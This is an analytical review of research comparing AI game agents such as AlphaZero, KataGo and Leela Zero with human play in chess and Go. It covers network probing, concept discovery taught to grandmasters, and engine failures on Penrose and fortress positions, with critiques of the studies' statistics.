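The dataset contains 94,565 games and 7,711,327 moves, played between 1610 and 2024. The prior record starts with 10,842 games from before 1960 and grows year by year, so the score compares each move only with earlier play. N is 1 if the move is absent from the record and 0 otherwise. V is the evaluation by the chess engine Stockfish, searching 15 steps ahead. To compute S, Yang and Tuzhilin used a neural network to convert each move into a list of numbers, then measured how far that list was from the average for the moves earlier players chose in the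 same position.

Yang and Tuzhilin tested the score against comments by chess annotators. Three language models selected the comments that clearly discussed creativity, leaving 639 moves, 78 per cent of them labelled "creative". The best version of the formula had an AUC of 0.636, meaning that it would rank a random creative move above a random uncreative one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simpler version reached 0.618. The formula therefore captures something that annotators call creativity, but only weakly. Yang and Tuzhilin consider this performance satisfactory for such a difficult task and compare it with a medical model that scored 0.60, but a result from an unrelated task is not a useful standard.

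One reason may be how Yang and Tuzhilin measured the parts. They describe using Stockfish's evaluation directly, which is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. A routine White move in a winning position would then have a high value, and a brilliant Black move could have a negative one. It would make more sense to use the change in evaluation that the move causes. Their view that truly new moves are rare in a large database can hold only near the start of a game. Later, most positions have no precedent, so N would nearly always be 1 and there would be no earlier moves from which to calculate S.

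Yang and Tuzhilin did not apply the score to games by AlphaZero or any other self-play agent. The score would need a better measure of value before we could learn much from such a comparison.

### Complexity in human and AI Go

Agents might also differ from people in the kinds of position they enter. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension.

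They used KataGo to predict which player would end up controlling each point. They then added a stone at random, repeated this several times, and observed which groups of stones and contested areas shifted together. From these shifts, and from distances and sizes, they calculated how strongly each group was linked to other groups and to contested areas. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these link strengths. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three groups with a link of strength w between each pair have a tension of 2w. A high value means one move can affect many unsettled parts of the board.

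Professional games from 2016 to 2026 had consistently higher tension than those from 2000 to 2015. Games by Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, had slightly higher tension than the recent professional games around the middle of the game. A set of 200 games between various tournament programs had much higher tension, but these programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and mismatches tend to produce unstable games. The difference remained when the researchers compared games with similar final margins, which partly addresses this concern. Leela Zero still seems the fairer comparison with professionals, and the gap between them is small.

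Tension was higher in random play than in professional play and higher still in beginners' games, and among human players it fell as rank improved. A general improvement in skill is therefore unlikely to explain the rise among professionals, which Cerioli and colleagues attribute to learning from AI. The timing only partly supports this. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked in 2016–2019. Early programs with Monte Carlo tree search existed by 2008, but they were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. AI may have accelerated a change that had already begun.

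The study also casts doubt on Kwon's proposal that long jumps between moves are a sign of superhuman play. Leela Zero's jumps were about as long as those of professionals, and professionals after 2016 played slightly closer to the previous move than earlier professionals had.

Cerioli and colleagues also compared errors, which they defined as moves that lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. While both sides had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, the tournament programs made such errors on 2.1 per cent of moves and modern professionals on 4.4 per cent. The professionals' error rate rose as the game went on, which suggests that people have learned to enter complex positions but still handle them less reliably than the programs do. Fatigue and time pressure could also explain the rise. The researchers acknowledge that KataGo's estimates may favour programs with a similar design.

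## Chess ideas in AlphaZero's network that human games lack

Researchers can find that an agent plays differently from people by searching archives and modelling human moves, but these methods don't identify the idea behind the difference. To look for ideas directly, they examine the network itself. AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through about 20 layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called activations. DeepMind researchers first searched these activations for ideas that chess players already have, and later for ideas that players lack.

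### Probing for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that had never seen a human game still represented human ideas. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. The bishop-pair concept, for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move, takes a range of values. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116.

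For each concept they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the activations z of one layer:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b to make the squared error small, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. AlphaZero's weights stay fixed. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability. If such a simple formula can recover mobility from a layer, the layer must contain that information in an accessible form.

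The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and tested it on other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always predicting the average value. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scored 0.

A probe can also succeed because the concept is easy to calculate from the board, or because any large network happens to mix its inputs in a useful way. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, the probes scored low on both. Scores for these concepts also stayed low during training until about step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the first ten layers and then levelled off.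 The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that concepts developed in a remarkably similar way in a second training run.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, so the researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, after about 128,000 training steps the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000, and much more from 32,000. Piece imbalance, another Stockfish concept, hardly mattered, although probes could recover it from the early layers.

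Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, found a similar order in AlphaZero's games before he had seen the other results. He studied matches between versions from different stages of training. The version after 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version after 16,000, which in his view had only a crude understanding of material. The version after 64,000 steps beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, and he attributed the difference mainly to a better understanding of king safety. The version after 128,000 steps judged more accurately which attacks would succeed. (For its match against the 64,000-step version, the article prints 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.)

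These results show a large overlap between AlphaZero's knowledge and that of human players. They can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside the overlap, because people supplied all the concepts and the positions came from human games. Some findings hint that part of it does. For instance, Stockfish's measure of threats matched the network's activations more and more closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The unexplained patterns might be new chess ideas, or just intermediate steps in choosing a move.

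### Two histories of the opening

McGrath and colleagues also compared the development of AlphaZero's openings with five centuries of human games. They measured variety by entropy, which is the average surprise, in bits, of a move drawn from a distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

White has 20 legal first moves. An untrained network gives them roughly equal probabilities, so the entropy of its move distribution is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy averaged 2.86 bits across several training runs, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, White opened nearly every recorded game by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1.e4), and the entropy was 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 moves. By the end of the 20th century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, or 3.7 moves.

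People began with one good move and added alternatives, while AlphaZero began with every move and discarded most. However, the human figures describe a population of fairly expert players, each of whom may have had a strong favourite, whereas the AlphaZero figures describe single networks, starting from when they knew nothing. Some of AlphaZero's remaining variety may also come from noise in its training searches, whose results the policy network learns to match.

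AlphaZero learned basic openings very quickly. Before training, the four most popular human replies to 1.e4 together had 20 per cent of the probability, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. Their share was about the same after 25,000 training steps but reached 80 per cent by 60,000. The probes began to detect many concepts at roughly the same time. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed the right concepts before it could recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation, but a general improvement in play could have caused both changes.

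Different AlphaZero training runs did not always settle on the same opening. In the Ruy Lopez, many players today consider two replies on Black's third move equally good, one of which is the Berlin defence. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 per cent. The other two gave it 7.7 and 5.5 per cent, and strongly preferred the other reply. Each run arrived at a main line of human theory, but chance events in training decided which one. A difference between one copy of AlphaZero and human practice may therefore be an accident of that training run rather than something people have missed.

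### Finding the idea behind a plan

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; released as a preprint in 2023 under the title *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people lack. Probes are usually trained on labels computed from a formula for the idea, but nobody can write a formula for an unknown idea, so they used AlphaZero's own decisions as the labels.

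From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers, along with many lines that it rejects. The researchers compared the preferred line with a rejected one that had a clearly lower value or fewer visits. They recorded the network's activations after each move of both lines, writing z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the rejected one. They then looked for a concept vector v, a list with one number for each activation, that solves the following problem:

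minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The product v · z multiplies each number in v by the matching activation and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and that at some step they were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one, so it picks out something that AlphaZero's plan increases. If the purpose of the plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum keeps most of the numbers in v at zero, which should remove irrelevant information. (As printed, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the conditions, so the actual calculation presumably requires some margin between the two lines.)

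Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice further by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. But each layer they searched has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer conditions than that, so some vector will nearly always separate the lines, whether or not it represents an idea. Because a useful vector must also work beyond that position, they looked for other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes of the concept.

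"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" chose its starting positions to favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. It compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger is expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two policy networks disagreed about the best move.

### Teaching the idea to a weaker network

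The researchers reasoned that a unit of knowledge should be teachable, so they tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose as the student the latest version that picked the same move as the final network in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

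For comparison, another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, which start from the version of AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations, the student that had studied a concept improved considerably more on new positions of the same kind. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it had reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play.

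This is good evidence that the prototypes share something a network can learn. But the student that studied a concept also improved more than the other student on random positions, so it probably learned some general chess too. It also started out as a weak player. If its training was comparable to that of the version Kramnik judged, it had learned only roughly how to value material and probably lacked ideas that every club player knows. Testing for teachability can therefore filter out useless vectors, but it can't show that an idea is advanced or new to people.

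### The novelty score

To assess novelty, Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's games. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in it. If the activations for every position are a weighted sum of the same three lists of numbers, the rank is at most three, however many positions the set covers.

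| | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The network's activations spanned about 5 per cent more directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games at layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into policy and value parts, and about 3.5 per cent more at layer 23, in the policy part. Schut and colleagues read this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, so they looked for new concepts in these two layers.

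They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. They extracted a set of basic directions from each group of games and measured how closely a mixture of k of them could reproduce the vector:

novelty = error using k directions from human games − error using k directions from AlphaZero's games

The error is the squared distance between the vector and the closest mixture. If it is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.25 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.05. The researchers used the same k for both groups, because otherwise the group with the higher rank would have an advantage. They repeated the calculation for several values of k and kept a concept only if the score was positive every time. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

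The score measures which games the network's activations fit better, not what people know. AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's games, so training rewarded it for telling apart the kinds of positions that occur in them, but not positions that occur only in human games. It might therefore represent its own games in more detail even if it contained no chess ideas that people lack.

The score is also partly circular. The researchers built the concept vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage in reproducing the vectors. A familiar idea could get a positive score for this reason alone. More than a quarter of the remaining concepts still failed, so the advantage is not overwhelming.

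The ranks count directions but do not identify them, so a higher rank for AlphaZero's games doesn't mean that their directions include all those from human games. A direction also need not correspond to a chess idea. AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and may contain more unusual positions, which could raise the rank. Schut and colleagues answer that the raw input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games, so the positions themselves are not more varied. This only slightly weakens the objection, because the network could respond very differently to two groups of positions that look equally varied as raw input. Although 17,184 positions are enough to reach the maximum rank in principle, the ranks might still have risen with more positions.

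Games from a separate training run of AlphaZero would be a useful comparison. If those games also had a lower rank in the network than its own games, the difference would reflect familiarity rather than a gap in human knowledge. One could also repeat the calculation in a network trained only on human games. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank there, the case that they contain new ideas would be stronger.

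### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts that none of the others received. The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation or label for the concept. Finally, they tried to solve four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two rounds of solving.

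The preprint gives the results as percentages, and the published article gives the number of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth grandmaster's second result, but its own gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's 44 per cent both fit 7 of 16.)

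All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines, although the fourth solved only one more. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 afterwards. Most of the individual gains could easily be luck. The third grandmaster solved eight of the 24 puzzles in the first and last phases combined, and if those eight were spread at random, five or more would fall in the last phase about a third of the time. The first grandmaster's gain is less likely to be luck, because all five solutions came in the last phase, which would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

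Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and became worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and Schut and colleagues call it statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain might still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

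A bigger weakness is that the study had no control group. Someone who has just seen a dozen AlphaZero solutions might learn to look for quiet, strange-looking moves in general, without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially since everyone knew that the puzzles came from AlphaZero. In a controlled study, some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles based on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. The researchers used much the same control for their student networks by training one on random positions.

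The scoring counts AlphaZero's move as the only correct answer. If a position has two equally good moves, a grandmaster who finds the other one gets no credit. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster might guess its move correctly without playing any better. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually at least as good, but the study measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than improvement at chess. Scoring both moves with a second strong engine would show how much worse the grandmaster's original choice was, if at all.

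Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles. They may have calculated the consequences rather than used the concept, but those moves at least were within human reach. The first grandmaster found none, which is better evidence that AlphaZero had ideas human players lacked.

### The bishop that retreats

In one of the puzzles, White must place a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square from which the bishop helps control the centre. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. In its predicted line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

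Black has used a move as well, so White's seemingly wasted move loses no time, and the only difference on the board is Black's pawn on h6. On its original square, that pawn would have helped shelter Black's king after castling, so the king is now less safe. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. A queen is usually counted as 9 points and the two smaller pieces as 6 together, so this would normally be a bad exchange. White gets no immediate checkmate in return and continues to bring out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

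Provoking a weakness is an old technique, and queen sacrifices are well known, though rare. As with Move 37, the judgement may be new, in this case that such a small weakness justifies a sacrifice so large and so slow to bring results. Schut and colleagues accept that any new chess concept will resemble known ones. They mapped the links between this concept and human ones, and found it connected to space and to recapturing pieces.

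It is less clear that the concept is a single idea. In another of its puzzles, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but thought the pawn advance was "not natural". The researchers say both puzzles involve improving the placement of pieces and exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, which could describe much of good chess. They add that the common element may not be obvious and that their descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of the four afterwards.

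The article's supporting material includes all the puzzles, so other researchers can check AlphaZero's moves with current engines. But they cannot repeat the search for concepts or the novelty score on the same network, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. Leela Chess Zero would be an obvious substitute for that network.

### Later work on concepts and explanations

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. A network might associate an idea with familiar arrangements of pieces and fail to apply it elsewhere. The study examines this problem in a different chess network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. Its rating is about 2,750 in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the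 start. To test whether the network recognises abstract concepts or only standard patterns, the researchers had experts label six concepts in 240 Chess960 positions.

The drop in rating measures the network's play as a whole, so it does not show which concepts failed to transfer or that AlphaZero's concepts would fail in the same way. But AlphaZero trained only on games from the normal starting position, and Schut and colleagues tested the student networks and the grandmasters on positions from the same source as the lessons. Teaching a concept with standard positions and testing it in Chess960 would be a harder test of whether the networks or grandmasters had learned a general idea.

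Schut and colleagues' method also produces no written description of a concept, so people have to work out the idea from examples. To address this, Press and Golubev score explanations of chess moves automatically, counting an explanation as good if it describes a motif that also applies in new positions. They found that leading language models did surprisingly badly, often describing superficial features of the board instead of ideas that carry over to other games.

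Their own method, BinProp, lets the same language models discover reusable concepts without further training. In one example, from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, it compares the move Anand played with the one Stockfish preferred, and looks for properties that appear in one continuation but not in the other. Schut and colleagues similarly contrasted preferred and rejected lines, but BinProp uses descriptions of the play instead of activations, so its results are in words a player can read. BinProp improved the score of every model tested and nearly tripled the average. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment.

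Such a score could help decide whether AlphaZero's bishop and queen puzzles illustrate one concept, since a description that fitted both should also fit new examples. It would not show that the concept was new, because motifs that beginners know, such as attacking two pieces at once, also apply in many positions. Testing for novelty would still require a separate comparison with what human players know.

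## AlphaZero on chess positions built to mislead engines

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. But people can easily judge some chess positions that AlphaZero gets badly wrong. Zahavy and colleagues collected two sets of such puzzles, including the Penrose positions mentioned earlier, to find out why. The puzzles use the normal rules of chess, unlike tests on chess variants.

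### Penrose positions and fortresses

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose issued a public challenge based on a chess position in which White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but all of them except the bishops are jammed together on one side of the board and cannot move. The bishops can only move on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another until each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

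Four of White's seven legal moves are safe king moves. The other three, two that capture a rook and one that pushes a pawn, lose because they release Black's trapped pieces.

Chess engines evaluated the position as an easy win for Black. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still put Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), an older engine, Fritz 13, gives Black a lead of almost 32 pawns. A draw under the 50-move rule is 100 turns away, and three bishops can reach too many arrangements in that time for any engine to search them all. With two of the bishops removed, Fritz found the draw within seconds. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose saying that human players understand the draw and "don't need to calculate the position".

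The same reasoning applies to a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the side with more material cannot break. In one example, each side has three pawns and White also has a light-squared bishop. Black's pawns are all on dark squares, where the bishop can't attack them, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Zahavy and colleagues also made versions with four and nine such bishops, the second of which could never occur in a real game. Someone who understands the one-bishop version can see that the others are draws too, but a program that relies on counting material will give White a higher evaluation as bishops are added.

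Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, found the Penrose challenge unconvincing. He expected an engine playing White to hold the draw easily even while evaluating the position as lost, though he had not checked whether older engines might capture a rook. He thought a better test would be a position in which a wrong evaluation leads to a wrong move, and he gave an example where White can draw only by sacrificing even more material.

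### Two sets of puzzles

The Penrose set contains 53 positions: 17 versions of the position described above, 12 versions of a second position by Penrose, and 24 fortresses and other blocked positions. AlphaZero searches each position and estimates the result on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw is 0.5 and a win is 1. A position counts as solved if the estimate is within 0.25 of the true result, and AlphaZero doesn't have to find a move. Friedel's objection applies here because AlphaZero could fail the test and still play the position correctly.

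The Challenge set contains 15 puzzles in which AlphaZero must find the right move at every step. In one, from a 1938 game, White has to promote a pawn to a bishop because any other piece would lead to stalemate, which is a draw. In another, from a game between Petrosian and Hazai in 1970, Black offers a queen as a trap. Petrosian took it, as many engines do, but White could have won by leaving it alone. (This position is also in the Penrose set.)

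### Training from the puzzle positions

Zahavy and colleagues first tested AlphaZero after normal self-play. They then trained a version that began half of its games from the normal starting position and half from puzzles drawn at random from the two sets, so each puzzle began about one game in 136. The agent was not given the solutions and had to find them through self-play. Finally, they added three cumulative changes to help it explore. In the test, each version ran one million search simulations per position.

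| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also start from later steps of Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also choose early moves more randomly | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also vary the 50-move count at the start | 94.11% | 100% |

AlphaZero might fail on these puzzles because it never encountered such positions in training, because it can't apply what it learned from other positions, or because it doesn't try the right moves often enough to learn from them.

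Lack of experience clearly caused much of the failure. Both versions used the same learning method and type of network. Changing only the starting positions raised the score on the Penrose set from 3.64 to 96.23 per cent, so neither the network nor the search made these positions impossible to learn.

Zahavy and colleagues also see this as a reply to Penrose, who has argued that human thinking is not entirely algorithmic. The result shows that an ordinary computer program can learn to evaluate such positions by trial and error. But this agent had practised on the test positions, whereas people can recognise the draw the first time they see the position.

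### Transfer to new positions

In two further experiments, the researchers tested the agent on positions from the Penrose set that it had not practised. In one, they chose 36 positions at random for training and held back the other 17. The agent solved 15 of the 17 (88.24 per cent). Many of these had close variants among the training positions, such as the same arrangement with an extra bishop.

In the other experiment, the agent trained on 36 positions and was tested on all 17 versions of the original Penrose position, which had been held back. It solved only two of the 17 (11.76 per cent). The main text describes this as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but according to the appendix, the training positions also included all the fortresses and blocked positions. The agent had therefore practised many kinds of position in which extra material is useless, but still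 failed on most positions of a new kind.

The solutions in the appendix also show a weakness in the Penrose set. Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87 per cent. The agent scored only slightly higher on the random split, at 88.24 per cent. On the positions it had practised, it solved 51 of the 53 (96.23 per cent), so it must have judged at least five of the seven wins and losses correctly.

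The failed transfer is some evidence that the agent had not just learned to call every strange position a draw. Fifteen of the 17 test positions are draws, so that rule would have scored 88 per cent, but the agent scored 12 per cent. The agent probably learned something specific to the arrangements it had practised.

The difference between the two experiments is large, but the 17 positions in the harder test are all variations on one arrangement. They are closer to one observation than to 17, and the agent might have done better if the researchers had held out a different family of positions.

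### Finding the right moves

After practising on the puzzles, the agent solved 76.47 per cent of the Challenge set. These puzzles need a long sequence of correct moves, and an agent that rarely plays the first one has little chance to learn the rest. When the researchers also started games from later positions in the solutions, the score rose to 88.23 per cent, though these positions gave the agent a partial hint. Choosing moves more randomly during the first 15 moves of each game raised the score to 94.11 per cent, which left one puzzle unsolved.

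Varying the 50-move count at the start of training games helped the agent solve every position in the Penrose set. In the earlier training, each puzzle began with the count at zero, so the rule produced a draw only after 100 more turns. The researchers also started some games with 20, 40, 60 or 80 of those turns already used up. From 80, the draw is only 20 turns away, which makes it easier for the agent to learn that neither side can make progress.

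Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Leela Chess Zero by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who found similar problems with fortresses. After a million simulations, the program often had not explored the correct move enough to choose it. In other positions it chose the correct move but still misjudged the result.

The gains from better exploration are small. The scores of 76.47, 88.23 and 94.11 per cent correspond to 13, 15 and 16 puzzles out of 17, so the first change added two and the second added one. These gains could easily be due to chance.

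The appendix lists 15 Challenge puzzles, not 17. The Penrose set is said to contain 53 positions, but the reported 3.64 per cent corresponds to two out of 55. The researchers may have changed the sets between experiments. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main finding that practice on the puzzles made a large difference.

### The effect of reduced training

The very low scores after normal self-play come from a much weaker player than full-strength AlphaZero, because Zahavy and colleagues used a reduced training configuration for these experiments that took less than a day instead of a week. A fully trained AlphaZero with 100 million simulations per position solved 45.28 per cent of the Penrose set and 30 per cent of the Challenge set. Longer search explains little of the improvement on the Penrose set, because a fully trained AlphaZero solved 40.88 per cent of it with one million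 simulations.

Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* gives only the lower scores for AlphaZero on its own, which makes it look worse at these puzzles than it is. Conventional engines also did poorly on them. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 solved 56.6 per cent of the Penrose set and 51.26 per cent of the Challenge set. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, solved only slightly more, 58.49 and 53.33 per cent. On the Penrose set, both scored well below the 87 per cent a program could get by always predicting a draw.

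All the versions in the table used the reduced configuration, so the comparison between training methods is still fair. But a stronger agent might transfer more of what it learned to new positions, and the study doesn't test this.

### A team of ten players

People usually can't add the right positions to an agent's training because they don't know in advance where it will fail. Zahavy and colleagues tried to make the training games more varied, without using the puzzles. With KataGo, researchers instead trained opponents to find the weaknesses.

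The researchers trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that sets which player the network acts as. The players also play against one another. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, says a group is more likely to include at least one player whose training covered something like a given puzzle.

Nine of the players receive a reward for playing differently from their teammates, in addition to the reward for the result of the game. The program records how often each player has each type of piece on each square, and finds the teammate with the most similar pattern. It then rewards the player for putting pieces on squares where it has them more often than that teammate does. For example, if a player has a bishop on g2 more often than its closest teammate, it gets a small reward for putting a bishop there. The reward shrinks as the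 two patterns move apart and becomes a penalty once they differ by more than a set amount, which is meant to stop the players from becoming so different that they play badly. The remaining player, player 0, is rewarded only for results.

The players developed different habits. One often moved its king's bishop to g2, and another castled later than the rest. However, they chose the same move more often when they searched for longer. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations, but only 1.65 with 100,000. The team therefore had more varied training games than a single AlphaZero, although grandmasters also play every move the team chose in eight popular openings.

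To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and a fixed rule then selects one player's answer without using the solution. Among the players whose value estimates are within a small margin of the highest, the rule selects the one with the lowest estimate. If three players estimate 0.62, 0.61 and 0.40 and the margin is 0.02, it selects the player with 0.61. This reduces the risk of selecting a player only because it overestimates its position.

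The following results are for fully trained agents with 100 million simulations per player. Hard Talkchess is a set of 200 puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 alone | Player chosen by the rule | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

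The last column counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten players solved it. No selection rule could solve more puzzles than this, and matching it would require knowing the solutions.

On the Challenge and Penrose sets, the selection rule did no better than player 0 alone. The usable improvement over AlphaZero on these sets therefore came from player 0's training, perhaps because it had met more varied opponents, and not from combining the team's ideas. But on Hard Talkchess, selection added about nine percentage points. According to the article's abstract, the team solves twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. The largest ratio in these results is about 1.8, on the Challenge set, and only if a puzzle counts as solved when any player solves it. The fully trained results also come from a single training run of each system.

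Ten players use ten times as much search as one, which could explain some of the team's advantage. To check this, the researchers let the best player search the same puzzles several times with different random choices. On 560 puzzles from Lichess, with the reduced training configuration, a team of different players still solved more puzzles than the best player did in the same number of attempts. Three separately trained copies of AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did, so even accidental differences between training runs can help.

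The team also played matches against AlphaZero from 74 openings, which grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen to reduce draws by giving one side a strong advantage. Both sides used 400 simulations per move. Player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing a player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points.

For these matches, the researchers chose the player with the best results in other games from the same opening against the same opponent. They left out the game they were scoring, so its result did not affect the choice, which was still based on 499 other repetitions. The additional 20 points are good evidence that different players are better in different openings, but not that the team could choose the right player for an opening it had never tried.

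Liemhetcharat thinks a varied team reduces the problem of generalisation but is unlikely to solve it completely. The Penrose results support this, since the ten players together left 45 per cent of the set unsolved.

### Grading how unfamiliar a position is

Zahavy and colleagues' puzzles show that an agent can fail on very unusual positions, but not how quickly its play gets worse as positions become less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, designed a test that could measure this. It has 500 positions at each of three distances from human play:

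- Familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, and do not occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The score is the centipawn loss, which is how much the chosen move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, as evaluated by Stockfish. If White's move reduces its advantage from 1.5 pawns to 1.2, the loss is 30. The maximum is 1,000, which is also the score for an illegal move. Unlike the scoring of the Penrose set, this measures the quality of the move and gives partial credit to moves nearly as good as the best one.

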